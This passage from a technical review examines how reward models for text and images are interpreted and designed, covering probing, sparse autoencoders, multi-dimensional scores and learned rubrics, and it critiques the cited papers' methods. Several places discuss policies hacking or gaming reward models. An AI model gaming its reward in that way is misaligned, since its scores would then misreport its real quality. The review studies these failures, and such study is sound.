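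Nadaf also added directions for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, to the Skywork model's activations. The score rose linearly with the amount added. This intervention reveals little, because the slope was about 2.9 times the direction's alignment with w for all six concepts, and a linear head would produce that pattern for any direction, meaningful or not. The directions for confidence and hedging both raised the score even though the two concepts are opposites, so the labels probably don't describe the directions well.

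### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers can also learn about a reward model by varying its input. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. The scores give each model's complete ranking of one-token answers to that question.

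Two models from the same developer ranked tokens quite differently. A Gemma-based one ranked love and wonder near the top, and violent words and slurs at the bottom. A Llama-based one ranked freedom above love, and its lowest-ranked tokens were mostly fragments of computer code, along with the word "homosexuals". Asking for the worst thing ever didn't simply reverse the order, since code fragments scored badly on both questions and evasive replies such as "depends" scored well on both. The score apparently combines whether a token is a sensible reply with whether it fits the question.

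The researchers then compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website whose users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of Wikipedia topics. The models' rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with each other. People ranked "Universe" first of about 7,500 topics, and the models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" dropped from about 200th in the human ranking to 6,591st in the models'. Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training is responsible, because words for minority groups often appear in answers that annotators rejected. The site's unrepresentative sample of users hardly explains a gap of more than 6,000 places.

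Such differences also come from the language model from which the reward model starts. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that Llama-based reward models initially favour words about agency, such as "decision", while Gemma-based ones favour words about community, such as "volunteers". Preference training narrowed this gap but did not close it, and the rankings settled about a third of the way through training.

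These experiments change only the answer, so they show which answers a model favours but don't identify the activations responsible. Some work on images is only correlational. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) used regression to predict HPSv3's scores for portraits from labelled facial attributes, and "attractive" was the strongest predictor. On another set of real photographs, beauty ratings correlated with the score at 0.35. But attractive faces might also appear in better photographs, which a regression on facial attributes wouldn't detect.

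### Splitting preference data into directions

Probes need labels for each quality. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, tried to find the qualities without any. Their method, called Decomposed Reward Models, has three steps:

1. For each of 550,000 preference pairs, subtract the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's.
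2. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.
3. Treat each direction as a reward head of its own, and test what it is good at.

The table shows how often an ordinary trained head and the best of the first 100 directions each picked the right answer. Both used activations from a small Gemma-based reward model.

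| Quality | Ordinary head | Best direction | Direction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 (tied with 26) |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 34 |

The researchers chose the best direction for each quality using the same test examples they measured its accuracy on, only a little over 80 per quality. If all 100 directions had guessed at random, the best would still have scored about 64%. The results for humour and user-friendliness are far above that, so the activations contain information that the ordinary head uses poorly. The gain for linguistic creativity may be luck. The directions also don't each match a single quality, since direction 9 did best on both user-friendliness and humour.

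Luo and colleagues argue that PCA approximates what Bradley–Terry training would learn, but their derivation doesn't work. It assumes that the differences between chosen and rejected answers average to zero. For small scores s, 1 − σ(s) is about 1/2 − s/4. With a penalty of λ‖w‖² on the weights, the best w then has to satisfy

Σw = −8λw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0. This makes sense, because if chosen and rejected answers don't differ on average, a linear head has nothing to learn. PCA finds the ways in which paired answers vary, whether or not voters care about them.

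The directions could still help to explain an existing score. They form a complete set at right angles to each other, so w is a weighted sum of them, and r splits exactly into one part per direction. Luo and colleagues instead use the directions as new heads, and combine them for each new user according to how well each head predicts a few of that user's votes. Their results are therefore correlational evidence about what the activations contain, and don't show what the original head uses.

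### Building readable features into the model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, change the architecture so that the score is a sum of features a person can read. They train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, taken at the last token of each sentence. For the 8-billion-parameter version, it turns 4,096 activations into 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at a time. They then discard the later layers, attach a linear head to the features and train on ordinary preference pairs, keeping the autoencoder fixed. The score is

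r = Σ wᵢ zᵢ

where zᵢ is how active feature i is and wᵢ is its weight. GPT-4o names each feature after reading passages that activate it. One feature, which GPT-4o linked to harmful actions and advice, has a weight of −0.00088, and another, for calculations and programming, has +0.00080.

The model with the autoencoder was no less accurate than an ordinary Skywork model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scoring 73.6 on RewardBench 2 compared with 71.8. The score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the autoencoder.

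The feature names are less reliable than the arithmetic. The feature named for ethical considerations also responds to a polite closing line that invites further questions, so its positive weight may partly reward such closings. A developer who trusted the name would miss this. A sparse decomposition alone doesn't determine which feature represents what, so *BiasReducer* (2026) trains selected features to represent chosen attributes, such as length and confidence.

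Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature. Scores rose for the chosen answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for all other answers. Changing the weight necessarily changes the score wherever the feature is active, so the result shows that the feature is mostly inactive in the other answers. But that group combined the rejected answers to safety prompts with all the answers to ordinary prompts, so it could hide a rise in scores for unsafe answers. *SteerRM* (2026) applies a similar intervention to existing reward models, suppressing formatting features without retraining.

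### Helpfulness against harmlessness

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) present the most detailed study of two qualities competing inside a reward model. They trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, training each of six GPT-2 and SmolLM2 networks on the helpfulness votes, the harmlessness votes or both, with three random seeds each time. To find the neurons that matter to each goal, they chose the 10% with the highest average activation on that goal's data.

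Setting those neurons to zero lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy on safety tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness models, the equivalent change lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on safety tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote one goal and suppress the other. But the detailed results suggest a simpler explanation. These are the accuracies on XSTest, which contains dangerous prompts that a chatbot should refuse and harmless ones that only look dangerous:

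| Reward model | Should refuse, before | Should refuse, after | Should respond, before | Should respond, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 71.2% | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 27.5% | 91.4% | 70.1% |

All four results moved towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. A harmlessness model that prefers almost every refusal gets most of the "should respond" pairs wrong, so any damage that makes its choices more random will raise its accuracy on those pairs. The ablation shows that these neurons matter, but not that they suppress the other goal.

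About half of the selected neurons were the same for both goals, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer. Zeroing the shared neurons in the models trained on both kinds of votes lowered performance by 10 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons specific to either goal lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Some of the overlap may be unrelated to helpfulness or harmlessness, because neurons highly active on any English text would end up in both groups.

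The best evidence of conflict comes from patching. Tanwar and Atanasova replaced the shared neurons' activations in a model trained on both goals with those from the helpfulness model, and separately with those from the harmlessness model. They recorded +1 if both changes moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On safety tasks, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for randomly chosen ones. If patching just damaged the model in general, accuracy would tend to move the same way both times, so damage can't easily explain the negative result. On helpfulness tasks, the average was only −0.04, which is very weak evidence of conflict.

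The conflict may also depend partly on model size. In the SmolLM2 family, training on both kinds of votes instead of one lowered validation accuracy by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. The open reward models in the other studies here mostly have 2 to 27 billion parameters, so they may be large enough to represent both goals with little interference.

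## Reward models that score each dimension separately

Probes can read qualities such as correctness from a reward model's activations after training. A developer with labels for each quality can also train the model to output a separate score for each one. Some of these models output only the scores, while others add written reasons or a range of plausible scores.

### Separate votes on each dimension

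*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which people compared 918,315 pairs of pictures on aesthetics, match with the prompt, detail and overall quality. Three annotators judged each pair. "Detail" covers texture, distorted faces and malformed hands and limbs, so it is close to the artifacts that most reward models in Hong and colleagues' test failed to detect.

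The resulting model, MPS (Multi-dimensional Preference Score), takes a prompt, a picture and a condition, which is a list of words describing one dimension. The list for detail includes "face", "hands" and "texture". The network compares the prompt with this list, masks the prompt words that are only weakly related to the list, and scores the picture against the rest. One network can therefore give the same picture four scores, one for each dimension. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the votes on each dimension.

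The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the votes on held-out pairs. Scorers that give only one score use it for all four columns.

| Scorer | Overall | Aesthetics | Match with prompt | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 62.9% | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| CLIP | 63.7% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% |
| ImageReward | 67.5% | 74.8% | 75.3% | 58.3% |
| PickScore | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
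| HPSv2 | 65.5% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 62.1% |
| MPS without the condition | 74.1% | 71.8% | 73.0% | 58.8% |
| One MPS model per dimension | 73.5% | 80.5% | 79.7% | 76.8% |
| MPS | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, which were trained on overall votes, predict aesthetics and prompt match fairly well but do poorly on detail. MPS without the condition predicts overall votes as well as the full model does, but is only 58.8% accurate on detail. A model trained only on the detail votes is 76.8% accurate. A scorer can therefore learn to find flaws in detail from the pictures, but high accuracy on overall votes doesn't show that it has learned to do so.

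Some of these numbers may be copying errors. HPSv2's row matches that of its predecessor, HPS, to within 0.01 points, and HPSv2's results for aesthetics and prompt match are exactly 10 points below those of MPS. The pattern for detail doesn't depend on HPSv2's row.

### A checklist with learned weights

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, divided the judgment into yes/no questions, 61 for images and 64 for videos. Annotators answered them for 48,000 images and 33,000 videos, and the researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model to give the same answers. The score is

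R = Σ wᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if the answer to question i is yes and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression on 44,000 human preferences between images sets the weights wᵢ. This is Bradley–Terry fitting with the answers as the only inputs, so anyone can read off the weights and see which answers put one picture ahead of another.

VisionReward's readable score was about as accurate as the opaque ones. On HPSv2's test set, it agreed with 81.7% of votes, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2 and 83.5% for MPS. On 500 new pairs of pictures from the generator SDXL, VisionReward got 59.5%, PickScore 57.6% and MPS 50.7%. That is too few pairs to tell whether VisionReward or PickScore is better, but MPS clearly no longer led. On six-second videos, VisionReward did much better than the next best model, with 72.1% against 62.5%. However, VisionReward had an advantage because that test used the same three video generators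 as its training data.

The questions cover the dimensions unevenly. By the paper's count, 25 of the 61 image questions are about fidelity, or how realistic things look, and only one is about whether the picture matches the prompt. For the chef-hat prompt, a single yes or no would have to cover the shape of the hat, the snowball and their positions, so even a long checklist can compress the dimension a user cares about most into one answer.

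### Labelled heads for text

The best-known design of this kind for language models is ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). Its developers took an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had already learned from votes, froze it, and fitted a new linear layer to predict 19 rated attributes, such as honesty and verbosity. A second small network, the gating network, reads the prompt and decides how much each attribute counts:

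r(x, a) = Σ gᵢ(x) (wᵢ · h)

Here h is the vector of activations, wᵢ is the head for attribute i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight given to that head's output for prompt x. Safety can count for more when the prompt is dangerous, and correctness can count for more when it is a maths problem. Each head is a linear probe whose output affects the score. For any one prompt, the values of gᵢ(x) are fixed, so the total score is the same as that of a single linear head, Σ gᵢ(x) wᵢ.

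Nadaf looked for signs of this design inside ArmoRM by measuring where in the network the score difference between two answers reaches half its final size. In the single-score Skywork model, this happened about 90% of the way through the layers for every quality tested. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier and varied much more from pair to pair. Nadaf attributes the difference to the gated heads. But ArmoRM's developers froze the layers before fitting the heads, so the layers do the same computation as in the single-score model they came from, and the heads can change only how the layers' outputs are turned into scores.

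ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench. Later models have matched that score with far less data, and the benchmark now has a harder successor, but researchers still use ArmoRM. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) uses its total score to choose between rewritten texts. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains small chatbots on mixtures of two ArmoRM attributes and evaluates them on five, so its measure of honesty is the score from ArmoRM's honesty head.

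### Training on votes and ratings together

Ratings of separate attributes are scarce. HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, has about 20,000 rated answers, while datasets of votes run to hundreds of thousands of pairs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined the two sources in a model called SMORM. It has one head for votes and another for attribute ratings, both of which read the same activations. The training loss is the sum of two parts:

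L = Bradley–Terry loss on the votes + squared error on the ratings

Unlike in ArmoRM, both parts also train the network underneath.

The paper links the two losses through the slope of the sigmoid function, which is never more than 1/4. If the predicted lead of one answer over another is off by one point, the predicted chance of winning is off by at most 25 percentage points. Accurate scores therefore guarantee accurate predictions of votes. The reverse isn't true, because adding five to every score makes them all wrong but leaves the predicted votes unchanged.

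Another theorem shows that joint training estimates both kinds of score more precisely than training either head alone. Votes and ratings both carry information about the shared parameters, so using both reduces random error. The proof assumes that one set of parameters is right for both. If voters reward length and raters don't, the two losses may push the network toward different representations.

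Another theorem, meant to explain why the votes head alone resists hacking, guarantees that the average attribute score is at least c times the votes score, minus a constant ε. But the theorem assumes bounded activations, and any two linear scores of bounded activations satisfy such an inequality if ε is large enough, so the guarantee means little unless ε is small.

The experiments are more convincing. The researchers trained reward models based on Gemma 2B and optimised a small policy against each, using prompts from a different dataset. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. When they averaged a votes model with a separately trained ratings model, the gold score rose steadily under PPO, but in best-of-n the combination did worse than the votes model alone because the ratings model was weak. With SMORM, the gold score kept rising under both methods. When the reward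 models were based on the larger Mistral 7B, even the ordinary votes model didn't show clear hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, so SMORM's benefit may be smaller for stronger models.

SMORM was about equally robust when only its votes head supplied the reward. Training on attribute ratings had improved the activations the heads share, so the attribute scores could be left out afterwards. On RewardBench, each kind of data improved the head trained on the other. With 40,000 votes and HelpSteer2's ratings, the Gemma model's votes head scored 71.0, compared with 64.2 for a model trained on votes alone. The Mistral model's ratings head rose from 66.0 to 79.9.

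The paper also reports that a 7-billion-parameter SMORM scored 89.0, compared with 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings. This is effectively a tie, though the paper reports it as a win for SMORM, which was also trained on the votes. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 90.4, the same as ArmoRM on these categories, using 20,000 rated answers where ArmoRM used 585,000. This is good evidence that votes can make up for scarce ratings.

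### Written reasons before each score

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, present a reward model for images that writes a justification for each dimension and then scores it from 1 to 4. The dimensions are faithfulness to the prompt, physical and visual quality, text rendering and, for edited pictures, faithfulness to the original. Written justifications are expensive to collect from people, so the researchers generated them from 80,000 existing votes:

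1. A 32-billion-parameter vision-language model, the teacher, sees two pictures and is told which one people preferred. It writes reasons and scores for each dimension.
2. The teacher then reads those reasons without the label and has to work out which picture won. About 72% of the texts pass this check.
3. An 8-billion-parameter student learns to write the surviving texts without seeing the label.

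The teacher also scores each picture separately, using the earlier comparison as a hint. It is instructed not to mention the hint and to present the assessment as its own.

The teacher therefore wrote these reasons to explain a verdict it had already been given. The check in the second step is supposed to remove invented reasons, but its prompt contains only the request and the written evaluation, without the pictures. It tests whether the reasons support the vote, not whether they are true. If the teacher falsely writes that the losing picture has distorted lettering, the evaluation still passes because it points to the right winner.

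Knowing the label made the student more accurate. It agreed with 64.2% of human votes on Multimodal RewardBench 2's text-to-image pairs, about the same as its much larger teacher. A student trained on the teacher's judgments without labels scored 57.4%, below the 59.4% that the same network scored before training. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 74.4%.

For reinforcement learning, RationalRewards averages the applicable dimension scores with equal weights. The table gives results on UniGenBench++ for three image generators, averaged over the benchmark's ten categories.

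| Reward used in training | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 60.7 | 78.4 |
| MultiReward, a scalar reward | 60.1 | 59.6 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B as a judge | 64.6 | 62.7 | 79.6 |
| RationalRewards | 67.9 | 65.8 | 81.1 |

The paper's own totals for RationalRewards are 1.5 to 4.8 points higher than these averages, although its totals for the untrained generators match them. RationalRewards ranks first on both measures. But Stable Diffusion's text-rendering score fell from 15.2 to 10.1 after training with RationalRewards, even though that reward includes text rendering. Training with MultiReward raised the score to 21.8.

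Wang and colleagues argue that such a reward is hard to hack because the model has to write its reasons for every score before giving it. In their charts, pictures got worse as a scalar reward rose, but this did not happen with RationalRewards. But the two rewards also differ in their underlying network, their training data and the qualities they cover. A fairer test would train the same 8-billion-parameter network on the same votes to give scores without reasons, then optimise a generator against each version.

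### A distribution over scores

Z-Reward, from Jin and colleagues, uses written reasoning during training but omits it from the final scorer. Annotators rate each picture on four dimensions from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, guided by 15 to 20 example pictures for each of the five main levels. The teacher, a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model, writes its reasoning for one dimension and then assigns a probability to each score level. If it assigns 70% to 4 and 30% to 3, the score is 3.7. A model that outputs only whole numbers would turn both 3.8 and 4.2 into 4, so the difference would be lost in training.

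The teacher is trained to match both the human rating of each picture and the difference between the ratings of two pictures. If people gave two pictures a 4 and a 3.5, the teacher should score the first half a point higher. Bradley–Terry training would keep widening that gap.

A 9-billion-parameter student then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities directly, by minimising

D_KL( teacher's distribution ‖ student's distribution )

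The student ranks pictures in the same order as people 88.6% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the teacher. A model of the student's size that writes its own reasoning gets 84.0% and needs about 750 tokens per score, while the student needs one. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the ratings without any reasoning gets 74.6%. So reasoning helped produce good training targets, but the student didn't need to write any itself. These results come from the developers' own test set, whose annotators followed the same guidelines as those for the training data.

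Most training pictures have only one rating per dimension, so the distribution's spread is the model's uncertainty about that rating, not a direct record of disagreement between people. The test pictures have several ratings each, but the reported measures compare only the average scores and their order with human judgments.

The student's score is differentiable, so its gradient can be used to train an image generator directly. All four dimension scores rose over 10,000 training steps, with realism and aesthetics improving faster than prompt match and physical plausibility. On 400 new prompts, the share on which annotators preferred the trained generator was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share on which they preferred the original. This is strong evidence that the reward is useful, but it doesn't show that scoring four dimensions caused the gain, because there was no run with a single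 overall score. The paper also doesn't specify how the four scores were combined.

### Do the scores measure what their names say?

When the labels for different dimensions are correlated, high accuracy on one dimension is weaker evidence that a model scores it separately. In the MPS data, Aesthetic Score agrees with 69.4% of the votes on prompt match, although it does not take the prompt as input. An "alignment" head could reach the same accuracy by scoring only beauty. The right baseline for MPS's 83.9% on prompt match is therefore at least 69%, and CLIP gets 82.7% without any preference training. The evidence for a distinct score is much stronger for detail, where no other single-score model exceeds about 62%.

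The problem gets worse as the correlation rises. Suppose ratings of correctness and helpfulness are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. A correctness head that copied the helpfulness rating exactly would explain 81% of the variation in correctness and order 86% of pairs correctly. It would get the other 14% wrong because the two ratings conflict there, and a developer wants a separate correctness score for those pairs.

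A better test changes one quality at a time. *RATE* (2024) uses rewritten texts to estimate how strongly a reward model responds to an attribute, and compares this estimate with the simple difference in score between texts with and without that attribute. For length, complexity and helpfulness, the simple difference was much too large. The same method could test labelled heads. If a rewrite introduces a factual error and changes nothing else, the correctness score should fall and the tone score should not change.

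Written reasons add another way for a dimension score to fail to measure what its name says. *VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a judge for videos with sound, points out that such a model can choose the right winner while its dimension scores don't support the choice. Annotators named the dimensions that decided each of their votes. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote evaluations of 9,146 difficult pairs, and the researchers kept only the 4,436 that picked the human winner and scored it higher on every named dimension. In a pilot, Gemini had picked the right winner in 60% of difficult pairs, so perhaps a fifth of its correct verdicts came with scores that didn't support them or a faulty format.

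VA-Judger's final training stage gives half the reward for the right winner and half for ordering the named dimensions correctly. The finished judge agreed with 68.4% of human votes, compared with 57.8% for the untrained model when it also wrote out its reasoning. This comparison doesn't show how much the dimension reward contributed. Z-Reward has no such check, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's score sometimes depends little on its reasoning, though they consider this rare.

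A dimension's name can also be too broad. VA-Judger scores consistency between video and audio, which includes both whether the sounds suit the pictures and whether their timing matches. After Huang and colleagues trained a video generator on VA-Judger's scores, a measure of whether the sounds suit the pictures rose from 0.091 to 0.265, but the timing error also rose, from 0.43 to 0.59. A single consistency score can hide that one improved while the other got worse. People still chose this generator's videos 62% of the time in a three-way comparison, against 28% for a version trained on separate automatic metrics and 10% for the original.

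### What separate scores add before the total

Once a fixed rule has merged the scores, training depends only on the merged score. A single head trained to predict the equal-weight average in RationalRewards would give the generator the same signal. Any advantage of scoring dimensions separately must come from better training of the scorer, as in SMORM, or from using the separate scores before they are merged.

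Researchers can use separate scores to choose training data. When Xu and colleagues selected video pairs for DPO by VisionReward's total score, the winner was worse than the loser on at least one dimension in 28% of pairs. Training on the selected pairs lowered the generator's prompt-match score from 1.73 to 1.70, but training raised it to 1.77 when those 28% were replaced with pairs whose winner was no worse on any dimension. The movement score fell from 0.053 to 0.034 with the original pairs and still fell to 0.042 with the filtered ones, although no winner in the filtered data scored lower on movement than the loser. VisionReward supplied all of these scores, so they don't show whether people would notice the difference.

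RationalRewards also uses its reasons to improve pictures without retraining the generator. If any dimension scores below 3, the model rewrites the user's request to address the fault, and the generator tries again. On PICA-Bench, which tests physical realism in edited pictures, this raised the score of the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext from 41.1 to 48.1, while reinforcement learning with the same reward raised it to 44.3. Rewriting the request without access to the first attempt raised it to 45.3, so more than half of the gain came from a more detailed request. For Qwen-Image-Edit, which started at 49.7, rewriting without the first attempt reached 51.0 and rewriting with it reached 55.7, so most of the gain depended on examining the picture.

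## Rubrics that replace one learned score with written criteria

A rubric is a list of written criteria, such as "includes every object in the prompt". A general-purpose model checks an output against the list. Unlike VisionReward's checklist, a rubric needs no specially trained judge, and developers can change the standard by editing a sentence. Most of the work then goes into choosing the criteria and their weights.

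### Learning criteria from 256 votes

AutoRubric-T2I, which Kao and colleagues propose in place of a learned reward model, derives both from 256 preference pairs, taken from either HPSv3's or PickScore's data:

1. Gemini-3-Flash, a vision-language model, looks at both pictures in a pair, explains why people preferred the winner and turns the explanation into general rules.
2. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judges every picture against every rule. A picture's score on a rule is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "yes".
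3. Logistic regression chooses which rules to keep and how much each one counts.
4. Gemini examines pairs that the weighted rules still rank wrongly, works out what the rules miss and writes new ones.

The scoring, fitting and rewriting repeat for ten rounds, each using 16 misranked pairs. Kao and colleagues set a pair aside after using it four times, because a vote that no rule can explain may be noise. They keep the rules from the round that does best on a separate set of votes.

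The regression minimises

λ Σⱼ |wⱼ| − Σᵢ log σ( zᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ Δsⱼᵢ )

Here wⱼ is the weight of rule j, and Δsⱼᵢ is the first picture's score on that rule minus the second's in pair i. The label zᵢ is 1 if people preferred the first picture and −1 if they preferred the second. The first term adds a penalty of λ for each unit of weight, so a rule that improves the fit by less than its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero. The second term is the Bradley–Terry loss with the rule scores as the only inputs. The final reward is Σ wⱼ sⱼ over at most 20 rules.

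The 256 pairs are about 0.02% of HPSv3's 1.17 million, but the method depends on votes beyond those pairs. An existing reward model helps pick pairs with clear winners, and choosing the best round takes further votes.

### A worked score

The table applies three of the rules learned from HPSv3's data, with their actual weights, to two pictures of the chef hat behind the snowball. The "yes" probabilities are invented.

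| Rule | Weight | Correct but grey | Well lit, no hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, sophisticated lighting and colour | 1.52 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Coherent subject and structure | 1.32 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All requested objects present | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.25 | 2.61 |

The picture without the hat scores 0.36 points higher, which corresponds to a 59% chance of getting the vote. Better light adds 0.76 points, and the missing hat subtracts only 0.40. A developer who sees this could raise the third weight.

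The full list shows that learning readable rules doesn't correct the voters' priorities. It has 19 rules with a total weight of 10.75, and the three about including the requested objects have a combined weight of 0.62. None mentions how objects should be positioned relative to each other. One rule, with a weight of 0.76, favours "compositional impact and atmospheric depth over literal semantic accuracy" when a picture is much more attractive, and lists object counts among the details that may be sacrificed. The weights also don't fully show each rule's influence, because a rule with a large weight hardly matters if the judge gives nearly every picture the same score on it.

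### Why negative weights didn't help

The regression can give a sensible rule a negative weight, so that a picture loses reward by satisfying it. This happens easily when rules overlap. If two rules about sharpness nearly always get the same scores, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 predict the votes about as well as 0.5 and 0.5. But a policy trained on the first pair could gain reward by satisfying one rule and violating the other.

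Kao and colleagues therefore keep only rules with positive weights. They compared versions of the method on MMRB2, a benchmark of 1,000 expert-judged picture pairs. They started from AutoRule, an earlier method that extracts rules from a model's explanations and weights them equally. With rules from HPSv3's data, AutoRule picked the preferred picture 59.1% of the time. Fitting the weights and allowing either sign raised this to 59.2%, while allowing only positive weights raised it to 60.1%. The full method reached 62.5%, and most of that further improvement came from using misranked pairs and choosing the initial 256 pairs for variety.

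Dropping negative weights makes each rule easier to interpret, but it can't remove a preference that exists in the votes. If voters accept wrong object counts in a beautiful picture, the method can still produce a rule that allows that tradeoff, as it did here.

### Better on new pictures, worse on familiar ones

On MMRB2, the learned rules scored 62.5% and HPSv3, a large reward model, scored 59.4%. On HPSv3's own test set, the rules scored 63.9% and HPSv3 scored 74.0%. HPSv3 is much better at predicting the votes it was built for, but the rules carry over better to pictures from other sources.

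But the rules may account for little of the MMRB2 result, because Qwen3-VL-8B is newer than the model underneath HPSv3. It scored 59.4% when it compared the two pictures directly without rules, the same as HPSv3. Adding rules raised that by about 3 points, roughly twice the standard error of either result. A strong judge apparently gains little from these rules. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, direct comparison scored 70.8%, and the learned rules scored 70.8% or 71.4%, depending on the votes they came from.

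Kao and colleagues emphasise a much larger gain, from 26.5% to 62.5%, over the same Qwen model scoring one picture at a time. Most of that gap comes from counting ties as errors. If ties count as half correct, the unaided model scores 58.0%. Fine-grained scores are still useful, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of pictures with equal scores.

The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on different rewards, and tested it on the prompt-following benchmarks TIIF and UniGenBench++:

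| Reward used in training | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule, equal weights | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Unlike HPSv3, the learned rules helped on both benchmarks. On UniGenBench++, equally weighted rules achieved most of the advantage over HPSv3, so selecting and weighting the rules mattered less than having a judge check written rules. On TIIF's short prompts, selection and weighting mattered more. The layout score on UniGenBench++'s short prompts rose from 73.1 to 76.9 even though no rule mentions positions, perhaps because the judge's answers depend on the whole prompt.

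These experiments lack a control run in which Qwen3-VL-8B rates pictures without any rules. In the RationalRewards experiments, an ordinary Qwen3-VL-32B judge improved the same generator's UniGenBench++ average about as much as the learned rules did here. That judge was four times larger, so the comparison is only suggestive. The final reward from the learned rules is still a weighted sum, so these results can't show that the improvement came from keeping the dimensions separate.

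Thirty graduate students each chose the best of four pictures for 20 prompts, and picked the one from AutoRubric-T2I 44.8% of the time, where chance would give 25%. The other three came from the untrained generator and from generators trained on a scalar reward and on AutoRule. The instructions encouraged the students to check objects, positions and other details of the prompt, which probably favoured AutoRubric-T2I because its reward checks them too. The reported margin of error, about 4 points, is too small because it treats all 600 choices as independent, though the study used only 20 prompts.

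### A separate rubric for every question

One fixed list can't include the facts that a good answer to a particular medical question needs. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead had a language model write a new rubric for each prompt, based on a reference answer. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

r = Σ wⱼ cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion j, and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

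In one example, the user asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The usual formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that meets all of them except the one for the recommended dose still scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

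Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This single holistic score worked best overall of their rubric rewards. Compared with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, it improved results by a relative 31% at most on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% at most on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

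Much of this benefit seems to come from the reference answers. In one set of runs, the small Qwen2.5-7B model had the following HealthBench scores after training:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference | 35.9% |
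| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone added nearly 8 points, and turning it into a rubric added about 4 more. Fixed generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain there may come from learning what that judge accepts. The GPQA-Diamond result is less vulnerable to this problem because its questions have fixed answers.

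### How good are model-written criteria?

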